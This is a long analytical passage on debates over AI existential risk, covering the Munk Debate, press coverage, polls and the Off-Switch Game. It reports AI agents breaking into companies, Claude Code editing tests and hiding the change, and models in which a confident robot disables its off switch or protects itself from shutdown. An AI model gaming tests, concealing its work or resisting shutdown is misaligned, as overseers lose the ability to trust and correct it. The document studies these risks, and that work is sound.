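Tegmark spoke first. According to the automatic summary in Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that a single mistake can do more damage as technology gets more powerful, from rocks to nuclear bombs. Learning from mistakes worked for weaker technologies, but he didn't think it would work for superhuman AI.

He described three routes to extinction. In the first, an AI relentlessly pursues a goal that doesn't match ours, which is the alignment argument from step 2 (goals) to step 5 (stakes). In the second, somebody tells an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible, which solving alignment wouldn't prevent. In the third, companies with AI chief executives and armies with AI generals defeat those without them, until people have handed over control and are no longer needed. This is a form of step 4 (failed correction) in which people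 themselves give up the means of correction.

Listeners on both sides complained that Tegmark didn't explain how AI would cause extinction. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster said he had given no credible mechanism. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who shared his worry wrote that the audience had needed a clear, step-by-step scenario. The complaint is fair, though a detailed scenario would have been easier for the other side to attack, as "AI 2027" later was for Pinker.

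LeCun replied that AI safety was an engineering problem. In an interview with The Hub (2023) just before the debate, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930, before anyone had built one. On stage he proposed "objective-driven AI", a system that chooses its actions to meet built-in objectives within safety limits. The objectives could include something like empathy. Engineers would start with a system about as smart as a mouse and check that it behaved well before building a smarter one.

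He answered step 2 with the built-in objectives and step 4 with the gradual testing. He also repeated Pinker's argument about dominance, adding that orangutans, unlike baboons and chimpanzees, do not want to dominate anybody. That addresses the worry that a machine would crave power, but not the instrumental reasons in step 3. He largely accepted step 1, on capability. He thought human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, as Steven Byrnes (2023) reports in *Munk AI debate*, but not through language models.

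LeCun's confidence depended on that last point. He told The Hub that language models were "intrinsically unsafe", and would remain so if scaling them up somehow produced human-level intelligence. He had a safer design in mind, but said he hadn't built it and didn't know whether it would work. He bet that language models would disappear within five years. His bet runs until mid-2028, but the leading systems of December 2026 are still language models, which developers have taught to reason. By his own account, then, the leading systems still lack the safety he promised, and they have become far more capable.

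Byrnes, who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, doubts that the new design would help. He expects it to produce an AI that pursues its own interests with no regard for people. In a comment under his post, he wrote that LeCun treats choosing an objective that makes the AI kind and subservient as the easy part. Russell had tried to show Pinker that this is hard because people always leave something out when they write down what they want.

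Bengio spoke third and began with step 1, arguing that the brain is a machine and that digital machines have an advantage over it because they can share what they learn. He then argued that once many people have access to AI smarter than humans, someone will almost certainly misuse it, through malice or misunderstanding. He also argued that people could lose control of it, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself (step 3) and its makers can't state exactly what they intend (step 2).

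On misuse, LeCun argued that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI. He pointed out that social networks already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. This approach works well when a single failure does limited harm, as one missed post usually does, but less well when one failure is a disaster. If ten people a year try to cause a catastrophe and defenders stop 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% in a given year and 63% over ten years.

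Mitchell, the last to open, denied that there was any scientific evidence of an existential threat. She considered three scenarios. A malevolent superintelligence, she said, was unrealistic for the foreseeable future, which denies step 1. A machine that took its instructions too literally would lack common sense, and so wouldn't be superintelligent. Terrorists might use AI, but she argued that they can already find out how to make weapons, and that a plot to kill everyone would have to get past many layers of institutions and technology. This last argument, which is about step 5, is her best, because an attack can kill a great many people without ending humanity, and neither Bengio nor Tegmark showed how misuse would go that far.

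Mitchell's argument about common sense is the same one Pinker made about machines misreading instructions. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she told Russell in an earlier Munk podcast that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by incomplete instructions. Byrnes answers her much as Pinker's critics answered him, with the example of an intelligent sociopath who knows what other people think about murder but isn't moved by it.

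### Which side has to supply the evidence

Mitchell had a good example of weak evidence. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why. She found that a person had suggested hiring somebody and had typed everything in. GPT-4 had no access to the web. In 2023 she could fairly say that such stories hid how much of the work people were doing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face three years later needed no such help, so this objection no longer applies to the best evidence for step 3.

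Mitchell also compared warnings about AI to unfounded fears about vaccines, which can lead people to give up something beneficial. Tegmark answered her demand for extraordinary evidence by asking for extraordinary evidence that superhuman AI would be safe. He had told The Hub that drug companies must persuade regulators that a medicine is safe before selling it.

The comparison with medicines supports a policy, but it can't show that the resolution is true, because a regulator may reasonably ban an untested drug that would have turned out to be harmless. The absence of a tested model doesn't show that the resolution is false either. Byrnes made this point with an example much like Alexander's alien starship.

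### What "poses a threat" meant

The debaters never agreed on how likely a catastrophe has to be before it counts as a threat. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a short post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Tegmark saying "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent" and LeCun calling the risk "negligible". Both statements can be true. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which is about one in a million per century. He had conceded the resolution if any chance above zero is a threat, but Tegmark hadn't defended it if "poses a threat" means "is likely to kill us".

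The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, read out Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which specifies how bad an outcome must be but not how likely. A listener who put the chance of extinction at 1% could therefore have voted either way.

Byrnes lists five other ways the two sides talked past each other. For example, they differed on whether to count the work of preventing a disaster when judging the risk. A resident of a city where fires rarely spread may say they are no great danger, while the fire chief thinks about them constantly. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would deal with it. Bengio answered that anyone who proposes solutions to a safety problem must believe the problem exists.

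Byrnes later put LeCun's view more sympathetically by comparing building dangerous AI to everybody jumping off a cliff at once. Humanity would die out, but nobody calls this an existential risk or campaigns against it, because people won't do it. LeCun told The Hub that if engineers couldn't make AI safe, they wouldn't build it, just as they abandoned nuclear-powered cars. His example is only partly reassuring, since a country that gave up nuclear cars lost little to its rivals.

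The speakers also kept arguing about dates and language models, although the resolution mentioned neither. Dates matter for deciding how urgently to act, but a meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 would still be an existential threat today. Byrnes thought Bengio came close to conceding that AI would be worth worrying about only if it arrived within 20 years. He thought Mitchell made the opposite mistake, and that nobody should be 99% sure that a technology is more than 30 years away.

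Byrnes also complained that both sides tried to make their opponents' view sound disreputable, and that all four debaters drifted from the question of whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it, though a person can think a problem is serious and still oppose a ban. Mitchell argued in her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction diverts attention from disinformation and bias. Byrnes observed that this assumes the resolution is false, since attention to extinction would not be a diversion if AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone.

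### How the skeptics won with 36% of the vote

Under the Munk rules, the side that gains votes between the first and second ballots wins, even if it still has fewer votes. On the first ballot, 67% of the audience voted for the resolution and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds.

The voting application failed at the end of the evening. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, which didn't settle the matter, and called the result a draw for the time being. He promised to email a ballot to everyone who had bought a ticket. Several different results then circulated:

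- The video of the debate showed 61% to 39%, according to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). This may have been a partial count. The 60–40 split that 3M's blog reports is probably the same figure, rounded.
- Munk Debates later posted 64% to 36%, as a reader noted under von Wendt's post.
- Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the official page, gives a swing of 3 points and a win for the skeptics.
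- Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* says that the skeptics gained 4 points.

Rounding can explain the difference between the last two. If the skeptics' share rose from 32.6% to 36.4%, the published figures would be 33% and 36%, which are 3 points apart, but the true gain of 3.8 points would round to 4.

Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. A swing doesn't measure how many people changed their opinions, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 9% of each camp changed sides for no particular reason. The supporters would lose 6 points and gain 3, and the skeptics would win by 3. The rule therefore favours whichever side starts with fewer votes, since it has fewer to lose.

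### What chance alone could do

Nobody has published how many emailed ballots came back. The table shows how far the result could have moved without anyone changing their mind, if all 3,000 people voted at the start and a random selection of them answered the email.

| Ballots returned | Largest swing to expect from chance, 19 times in 20 | Chance of a swing of 3 points or more, in either direction |
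|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.0 points | 24% |
| 600 | 3.4 points | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 1% |
| 1,500 | 1.7 points | under 0.1% |

A 3-point swing is within the range of ordinary chance if a fifth of the audience replied, but not if half did. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because some people probably missed the first vote too.

The people who answered were also not a random sample. If 30% of the supporters and 34% of the skeptics had returned their ballots, the result would have been 64% to 36% even if nobody had changed their mind. More ballots would not have fixed this bias. Skeptics who wanted their side to win had a reason to reply, as did supporters who feared losing.

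The vote is even weaker evidence of what the public thought. The audience was made up of people who could get to a concert hall in Toronto and were willing to pay for an evening on AI, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement had put extinction in the news. The calculation in the table measures only how well the ballots represent that audience.

Von Wendt was sure his side had the better arguments, but he still thought LeCun and Mitchell came across as convincing. He suggested that Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look moderate by comparison. That is plausible, but the swing in the vote was too small to confirm it.

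Von Wendt originally reported in his post that Bengio put the probability of existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. A reply, evidently from Bengio, explained that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop. Von Wendt had applied an estimate for step 1 to all five steps.

### Where the four stand now

Tegmark wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public supports building it. He defended this position in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025). Bengio has founded LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, and is developing "scientist AI", his term for a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* covers the 2026 Davos panel where he described this work. LeCun runs his own AI company and still says he isn't worried, according to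 Alexander's October 2026 article on the industry's motives.

Mitchell still criticizes AI hype. *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* (2025), by Narayanan and Mitchell, discusses her example of asking ChatGPT to draw a room with no elephant in it. ChatGPT failed, then assured her that the picture contained no elephant.

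## Press coverage that pairs famous warners with famous skeptics

Much of the public met the argument about existential risk in news stories that paired a famous person's warning with somebody else's doubts. Ordinary habits of journalism produce this pairing. Reporters cover celebrities' remarks even when the remarks aren't new, and in 1965 the researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge listed the involvement of elite people among the things that make an event news. A reporter on a deadline can't find out whether AI will destroy humanity, so it is safer to quote someone who disagrees. In 1972 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman called such quoting a ritual that protects reporters from the charge of bias when they can't establish the facts. A well-known dissenter is more useful than an obscure one because readers recognize the name and may enjoy the quarrel.

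Famous names have been prominent in AI coverage. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute studied 760 articles about AI that British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018 and found that nearly 12% mentioned Musk.

### Examples from 2014 to 2023

The clearest example is an exchange between Pinker and Musk. In February 2018, Pinker said on a Wired podcast that if Musk were serious about the threat from AI, he would stop building self-driving cars. Musk replied on Twitter that if even Pinker didn't understand the difference between a car's narrow AI and general AI, humanity was in deep trouble. CNBC ran a story about the reply. The exchange addressed only step 1, capability, and didn't explain why a general system might be dangerous.

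The previous summer, Zuckerberg had called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible", and Musk had replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Newspapers covered this as a feud between billionaires.

Other stories fit the pattern less well. When the BBC reported Hawking's warning in December 2014, it quoted a dissenter few readers would have recognised, Rollo Carpenter, who had built the chatbot Cleverbot. After the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, the news agency AFP quoted Marcus, by then a well-known critic of AI companies. The story, which CGTN published as *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), notes that he had signed the March letter calling for a pause in AI development but not the later statement about extinction. He asked why people who really believed in an existential risk were working on the technology. Nobody seems to have counted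 how often the press chose a famous skeptic and how often it chose somebody closer to the field.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The largest wave of coverage began on 8 September 2026, when Coxon, a 27-year-old who wasn't famous, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely fear their own technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The post had 169 million views a week later, when Osterhout (2026) reproduced it in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*.

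Coxon's warning carried weight because of his position inside the industry, and better-known insiders soon supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more worried. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

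On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". According to Ball, the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Coxon also appeared on CNN, PBS and Fox News. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) highlighted his remark that AI's development doesn't look that different from *Terminator*.

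Some of the first replies were about Coxon himself. The political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that he was surprised anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Tenbarge (2026) repeated the figure in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, but allowed that it might have been a few months. Coxon told the news site Axios that he had spent about four months at Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI for more than two years before that. Marcus suspected that the error came from a profile written by AI.

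He spent about three years at two companies, which is long enough to learn what his colleagues thought, but the length of his employment has almost no bearing on whether they were right.

### What the critics disputed

Marcus published his rebuttal two days after the resignation. He defended Coxon against what he called lies about his career and accepted his testimony that many people at the two companies fear extinction. But he thought journalists rarely separated that testimony from the prediction that extinction will happen. Anyone predicting a fight between humans and machines needs to know about politics and war, and skill at training models gives a person no special knowledge of either.

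His main objection was to step 5, stakes. He expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, but said he had never seen a sophisticated account of how a hostile one would kill every last person. He thought the best attempt was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, but found that part of it weak. His objection is a good argument against confident predictions of extinction, but a weaker one against the alignment argument, in which people could also survive and permanently lose control. His title denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but doesn't rule out that it will do so later.

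In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), the political writer Michael Lind argued that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. In his view, lawmakers should regulate AI's uses in medicine, commerce or defence rather than AI as a single technology. This approach suits harms within one industry, but it is harder to apply to a system that breaks out of a test and into another company's computers, because the trouble begins before anyone has put the system to use.

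Lind claimed support from both President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. But in the post he quotes, Khan wrote only that AI companies are not exempt from current law. She added that governments "can and must" pursue new efforts as well.

In October the magazine Quillette, which had just published Pinker's first letter to Alexander, interviewed Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979. The interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), begins with the "hysteria in the media". Kaplan said the public fears that machines will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up, and he called this idea complete nonsense. That is a fair answer to some of the coverage, but it doesn't address Hubinger's worry that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.

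By this time Searle and Dennett had died, and Pinker was the most visible of the older skeptics from outside the field. Even he wrote under a line conceding that "the dangers of AI are real". Editors looking for a skeptic mostly chose people from the field. CBS News' *AI risks* (2026) set three people who gave warnings, among them Hinton and Kokotajlo, against Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research program. For *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"* (CBS News, 2026), the network's Pittsburgh station chose as its skeptic a Carnegie Mellon professor who specialises in AI security. The headline of *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) paired two famous men by adding that LeCun thought Amodei was "deluded". All three skeptics have technical credentials, so this coverage doesn't support the idea that editors pass over specialists for celebrities.

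### The claim that industry groups promoted the backlash

Johnston (2026) argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that people linked to the AI industry were amplifying much of the criticism. Using AI tools, he searched Twitter by keyword and collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine existed before Coxon's resignation and rose sharply after it.

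The accounts he found most active included those of:

- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with industry ties
- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that helps to pay for such groups
- the White House, which shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The evidence shows that organisations with money at stake joined the backlash enthusiastically, but not that they started or directed it. Johnston looked for accounts that were spreading the criticism, so his sample can't be used to estimate what share of it came from industry. A sudden rise in criticism would also be expected after a post with 169 million views, even if the critics hadn't coordinated. He acknowledges that several of the busiest accounts had no known connection to the industry, and that some belonged to people on the left who dismiss the fears as corporate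 hype.

Johnston isn't neutral either, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. He grants that well-funded groups are also trying to spread the warnings. One of them, Public First Action, launched a $15 million project in July 2026 to win Republicans over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Leading the Future had begun with more than $100 million from donors including Brockman, OpenAI's president. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the group reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and that groups favouring AI safety had by then become a major source of campaign money.

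None of this explains Marcus, Ball or Pinker, whom Johnston doesn't accuse. They had held their views for years.

### Whether the pairing is false balance

False balance means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion is not evenly split. The idea draws heavily on *Balance as Bias*, a 2004 study by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff. They sampled 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation alone explained it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution. Climate scientists were by then far more united than the first group of articles suggested.

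Experiments show that this kind of pairing easily misleads readers. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) gave all participants a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Those who also read comments from one expert on each side saw less agreement among the experts, and were worse at telling the issues on which experts agreed from those on which they didn't. Adding a sentence about the state of expert opinion to an article may therefore not undo the effect of quoting one expert from each side.

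AI differs from climate change because the experts are divided. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10%. In the more recent survey that Alexander cited, slightly more than half gave at least 10%. A programme that pairs a seriously worried researcher with one who isn't therefore represents the field fairly.

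Pairing the two ends of the range is less fair. Suppose ten researchers put the chance of extinction at 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Their median is 5%, and four of the ten say at least 10%, which is close to what Grace and colleagues found. A producer who invites the first and the last has balanced the panel, but viewers will think that experts either rule out extinction or put its chance at 50%, when eight of the ten hold neither view. LeCun's "zero concerns" is nearly as unusual among researchers as a prediction of certain extinction.

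Whether coverage is balanced also depends on the claim. Many researchers think AI might cause extinction at some point, but Coxon spoke of the end of the decade. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A story presenting experts as evenly split on extinction by 2030 would have exaggerated the support for Coxon's date. AI has since advanced much faster than many of those researchers expected, so their forecasts are a poor guide to their views now.

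The surveys also have weaknesses. Only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and AI researchers may not know the argument well. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas, though people who aren't worried also have little reason to study them. An editor who replaces Pinker with an AI researcher gains technical knowledge, but not necessarily a better answer to step 3.

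Several critics of the coverage in September and October 2026 complained, by contrast, that reporters gave the skeptics too little room. Ball wrote that there was "remarkably" little questioning of where the claims came from, and quoted the linguist Emily Bender's objection to how the coverage established who counted as an expert. In France, Prévost called the coverage a journalistic failure in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (2026). Linehan thought it left readers without enough answers, in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026).

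The harshest critic was Bode (2026), who wrote in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the press had spread the "vibes" of one young employee and that neither Coxon nor anyone else had offered evidence. He was right that a resignation is not evidence of what a future machine will do. But he described the warning as a claim that software had become sentient, while the posts that set off the coverage were about self-improving superintelligence. Coxon also wasn't alone, since more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had called in July for ways to control the pace of development.

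### What the public thinks

If famous skeptics had cancelled out the warnings, few people would be worried by now. Polls show the reverse.

| Poll | Date | Result among American adults |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | 61% think AI could threaten civilization |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
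| AP-NORC | October 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 8% too slowly |

The rise from 46% to 73% may partly reflect different questions, since it is easier to agree that something could threaten survival than that it will end the human race. The AP-NORC question doesn't mention extinction, so people who fear for their jobs may have given the same answer as people who fear extinction. Being "somewhat concerned" also requires no sacrifice, and the polls don't measure how many people would give up anything to reduce the risk.

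Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research that suggests AI gained more importance to the public in the week after Coxon's post than in the whole previous year. News of AI agents breaking into real companies had also come out that summer, so the concern was not all due to Coxon.

The most famous skeptic of September 2026 was President Trump, who wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were a hoax. In the AP-NORC poll published about three weeks later, majorities of both parties still said AI was developing too fast. His followers don't seem to have changed their minds in large numbers, though nobody can say how many would have been worried if he had kept quiet.

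### Whether extinction stories crowd out other concerns

Many skeptics, including Acemoglu and Lennard, feared that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern throughout.

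This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't address the form that applies to institutions. A newspaper has one front page and a legislature has limited time, so a month of stories about extinction could displace stories about workers even if every reader still cared about both. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to a few headlines, and months of coverage might have a different effect.

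### Whether the messenger matters

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of famous skeptics on fear of AI. Hoes and Gilardi varied the message without attributing it to anyone, and the polls don't record which skeptics people had heard of.

The name attached to an argument can affect how people respond to it. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, which argued that atomic submarines were feasible, was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across four topics, about 23% of opinions shifted toward the article's position with a trusted source and about 7% with a distrusted one. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. If fame works the same way,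 Pinker's name may help his case when someone reads it and do little a month later. But Oppenheimer was an expert as well as a celebrity, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fame from that of expertise.

Researchers could test this directly with a simple four-group experiment. The first group would read a warning alone, and the second would read the same warning with a reply from Pinker. The other two would read the warning with the identical reply, attributed to an unknown AI researcher for the third group and to an unknown person with no credentials for the fourth. Comparing the second and fourth groups would show how much Pinker's name adds, and including the third would show whether expertise adds more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in concern from 73% to 70%, the researchers would need about 3,500 people per group, or 14,000 in all, which is only somewhat more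 than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

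## How AI safety writers answered the famous skeptics

Russell's podcast with Pinker and Alexander's public letter were replies to one man. But the famous skeptics often made the same few objections, so AI safety proponents also wrote general replies. They collected objections in lists, reworded their case to avoid common misunderstandings, and wrote books for the general public.

### Lists of myths and excuses

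In the mid-2010s, the Future of Life Institute published a page of myths about advanced AI that paired each mistaken worry with one the institute considered justified. It argued that people should worry less about machines turning evil or becoming conscious, and more about machines becoming competent while having goals that conflict with ours. In response to fears about robots, it said that a misaligned system could cause harm without a body if it had an internet connection.

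The page concedes a lot to the skeptics, since Pinker also mocked the idea of evil robots. It listed "superintelligence is just years away" as a myth and answered that superintelligence was at least decades away, which few people who follow the field closely would now state as a fact.

Russell wrote a fuller catalogue for a chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019). He sorted the objections into three main groups:

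- Denial, such as saying that superhuman AI is impossible or that it is too soon to worry.
- Deflection, such as saying that nobody can control research, or changing the subject to AI's benefits.
- Simple fixes, such as switching the machine off, keeping it in a sealed box or merging with it.

Stuart Russell answered many skeptics with comparisons. To those who said it was too soon to worry, he replied that if an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 50 years, nobody would wait 49 years to start work. When others said superhuman AI was impossible, he recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

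The asteroid analogy is a good answer to people who accept the danger and dispute only its timing. The Rutherford story shows that a great expert can be wrong, but it is a single example, chosen because the expert turned out to be wrong. Other experts were right when they said that perpetual motion was impossible.

A catalogue that answers objections one at a time can also mislead. Russell could show that no single objection eliminates the risk, but several partial objections can together reduce it substantially. If a reader thinks each of five independent objections cuts the risk by 30%, only about 17% of the original risk remains.

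### Replacing the loaded words

Many objections depend on the meaning of words like "intelligent" and "want", so AI safety writers tried to state their case without them. In his reply to Searle, Häggström did this by putting a "z" in front of every mental term. Hawking told Reddit users in 2015 that the real risk was competence, not malice.

Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who directs New York's Hayden Planetarium, chairs a yearly public debate where speakers have answered his doubts about AI. In the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018), he said his deepest doubt was about consciousness. He took the shelves of books on the subject as a sign that nobody understands it, so he didn't see how anyone could declare that a smart enough computer would be conscious. The computer scientist Michael Wellman answered that consciousness might not matter,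 because people would still have to deal with a machine that could do every job as well as they can. Max Tegmark defined intelligence as "the ability to accomplish goals", good or bad. When a girl in the audience asked whether an AI with emotions might stop liking humans, Tegmark replied that a heat-seeking missile is dangerous without any emotions.

The missile example is a good answer to Searle's kind of objection, but it doesn't support step 2 (goals), because a missile that hits its target is doing what its makers intended.

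Rewording works best when it reveals an assumption. For example, "A superintelligent AI will want to survive" can be restated without the loaded words as "A system that plans better than its operators, and ranks plans by whether a task gets done, will rank plans in which they switch it off below plans in which they don't, unless something else in its ranking outweighs this." The second version is clumsy, but critics can't answer it by saying that machines have no desires. A much better question, which they can still ask, is why engineers couldn't supply the "something else" in the last clause.

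Some listeners reject even a careful description of what an AI does. On a March 2026 panel in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), Soares described how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes edits the tests its program is supposed to pass. When the user objects, it agrees, but may then edit the tests again and hide the change better. Tyson suggested that Claude Code wants to make people happy, and Soares warned that "want" was a difficult word. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, still complained that Soares was using human words for a system that predicts the next word.

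The statistician Cynthia Rush said on the same panel that she found it hard to see how AI could become so dangerous, at least soon, because it is "still math at the bottom". The reply was that a house cat is only biochemistry and can't kill you, but that doesn't mean tigers don't exist. This shows that AI isn't safe just because it is math. It doesn't show whether developers are about to build a dangerous system, which depends on how capable that system would be.

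### "Just unplug it"

The simplest proposed fix is to switch the machine off. Tyson endorsed it in 2015 on his podcast StarTalk, after playing an interview in which Musk called superintelligence perhaps more dangerous than nuclear weapons. His guest Bill Nye, the science presenter, pointed out that somebody has to keep the power stations running, and asked what would happen if people unplugged the machine. According to Motherboard's *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots*, Tyson gave the standard answer, that people like Musk expect the machine to prevent this. Nye thought the problem sounded solvable, and Tyson came to agree. "At some point, you just unplug the dude," Tyson says in StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*. SelfAwarePatterns' *Neil deGrasse Tyson interviews Elon Musk*, a blog post from April 2015, remarks that neither man was particularly worried.

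The objection that people could switch off a dangerous AI is serious, because today's AI systems run on chips in buildings whose owners can cut the power. But the owners also have to notice the problem in time, reach every copy of the system, and be willing to lose whatever it was doing for them.

The first two conditions can fail even when the software has no intelligence. The trading program that ruined Knight Capital ran for 45 minutes before anybody stopped it. Motherboard gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer virus that unplugging one machine could not stop. It damaged uranium enrichment equipment in Iran and later turned up in Russian nuclear plants.

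In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell answers the suggestion that people could just switch off a dangerous AI. He argues that a sufficiently capable system would already have thought of the off switch and taken steps to protect itself.

Other replies are weaker. The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) answers the same question by saying that nobody would expect to unplug a heat-seeking missile or an invading alien fleet. But those belong to an enemy, whereas Tyson and Nye were talking about a machine that its owners can still unplug. The comparison assumes that the owners have already lost control.

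An audience member at the 2018 debate asked whether switching off a sentient machine would be murder. Tegmark answered that the law already lets police stop a conscious human who is trying to kill somebody.

### The off-switch game

Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, looked for an AI design that would not disable its off switch. They published the result in 2016 as *The Off-Switch Game*.

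Suppose a robot is thinking of booking a hotel for its owner. It wants whatever she wants, but it isn't sure what that is. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would like the hotel, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −20. It has three options:

- It can book the hotel at once, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
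- It can tell her the plan and wait. If she likes the hotel, she lets the robot go ahead. If she hates it, she switches the robot off. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by waiting, so it has a reason to keep the switch working. If she presses the switch, the robot learns that the booking was a bad idea and avoids a loss of 20.

In general, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), where *U* is the action's true value to the owner. This is always at least as much as acting at once or switching off would be worth, because the owner blocks the action when *U* is negative and allows it otherwise.

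Now suppose the robot is certain that the hotel is worth +10. Booking it at once and waiting are then both worth 10, so the robot learns nothing from the owner's decision. Like the coffee robot, it does better by disabling the switch if there is even a small chance that she will press it by mistake.

The next table uses the same payoffs but lets the owner make mistakes. The last column shows how often she can choose wrongly, in either direction, before the robot does better without her.

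| Robot's confidence that she would like the hotel | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if she never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting is still best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% sure it is right will therefore ignore an owner who is wrong one time in 20. That can be the right decision, and it is dangerous only if the robot's confidence is misplaced. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't stop on a motorway just because a toddler in the back pressed a button.

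The model depends on strong assumptions. The owner has to know what she wants and see the plan before the robot carries it out. The robot must care only about her preferences, treat her decision as evidence about them, and include the true value among the possibilities it considers.

The main criticism concerns these last conditions. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that a programmer's mistake in setting up the robot's uncertainty can remove its reason to obey. If nobody included the possibility that its owner values her privacy, for example, the robot could become certain of the wrong answer about what she wants and conclude that she was pressing the switch by mistake. The builders' error can therefore make the off switch fail when it is most useful.

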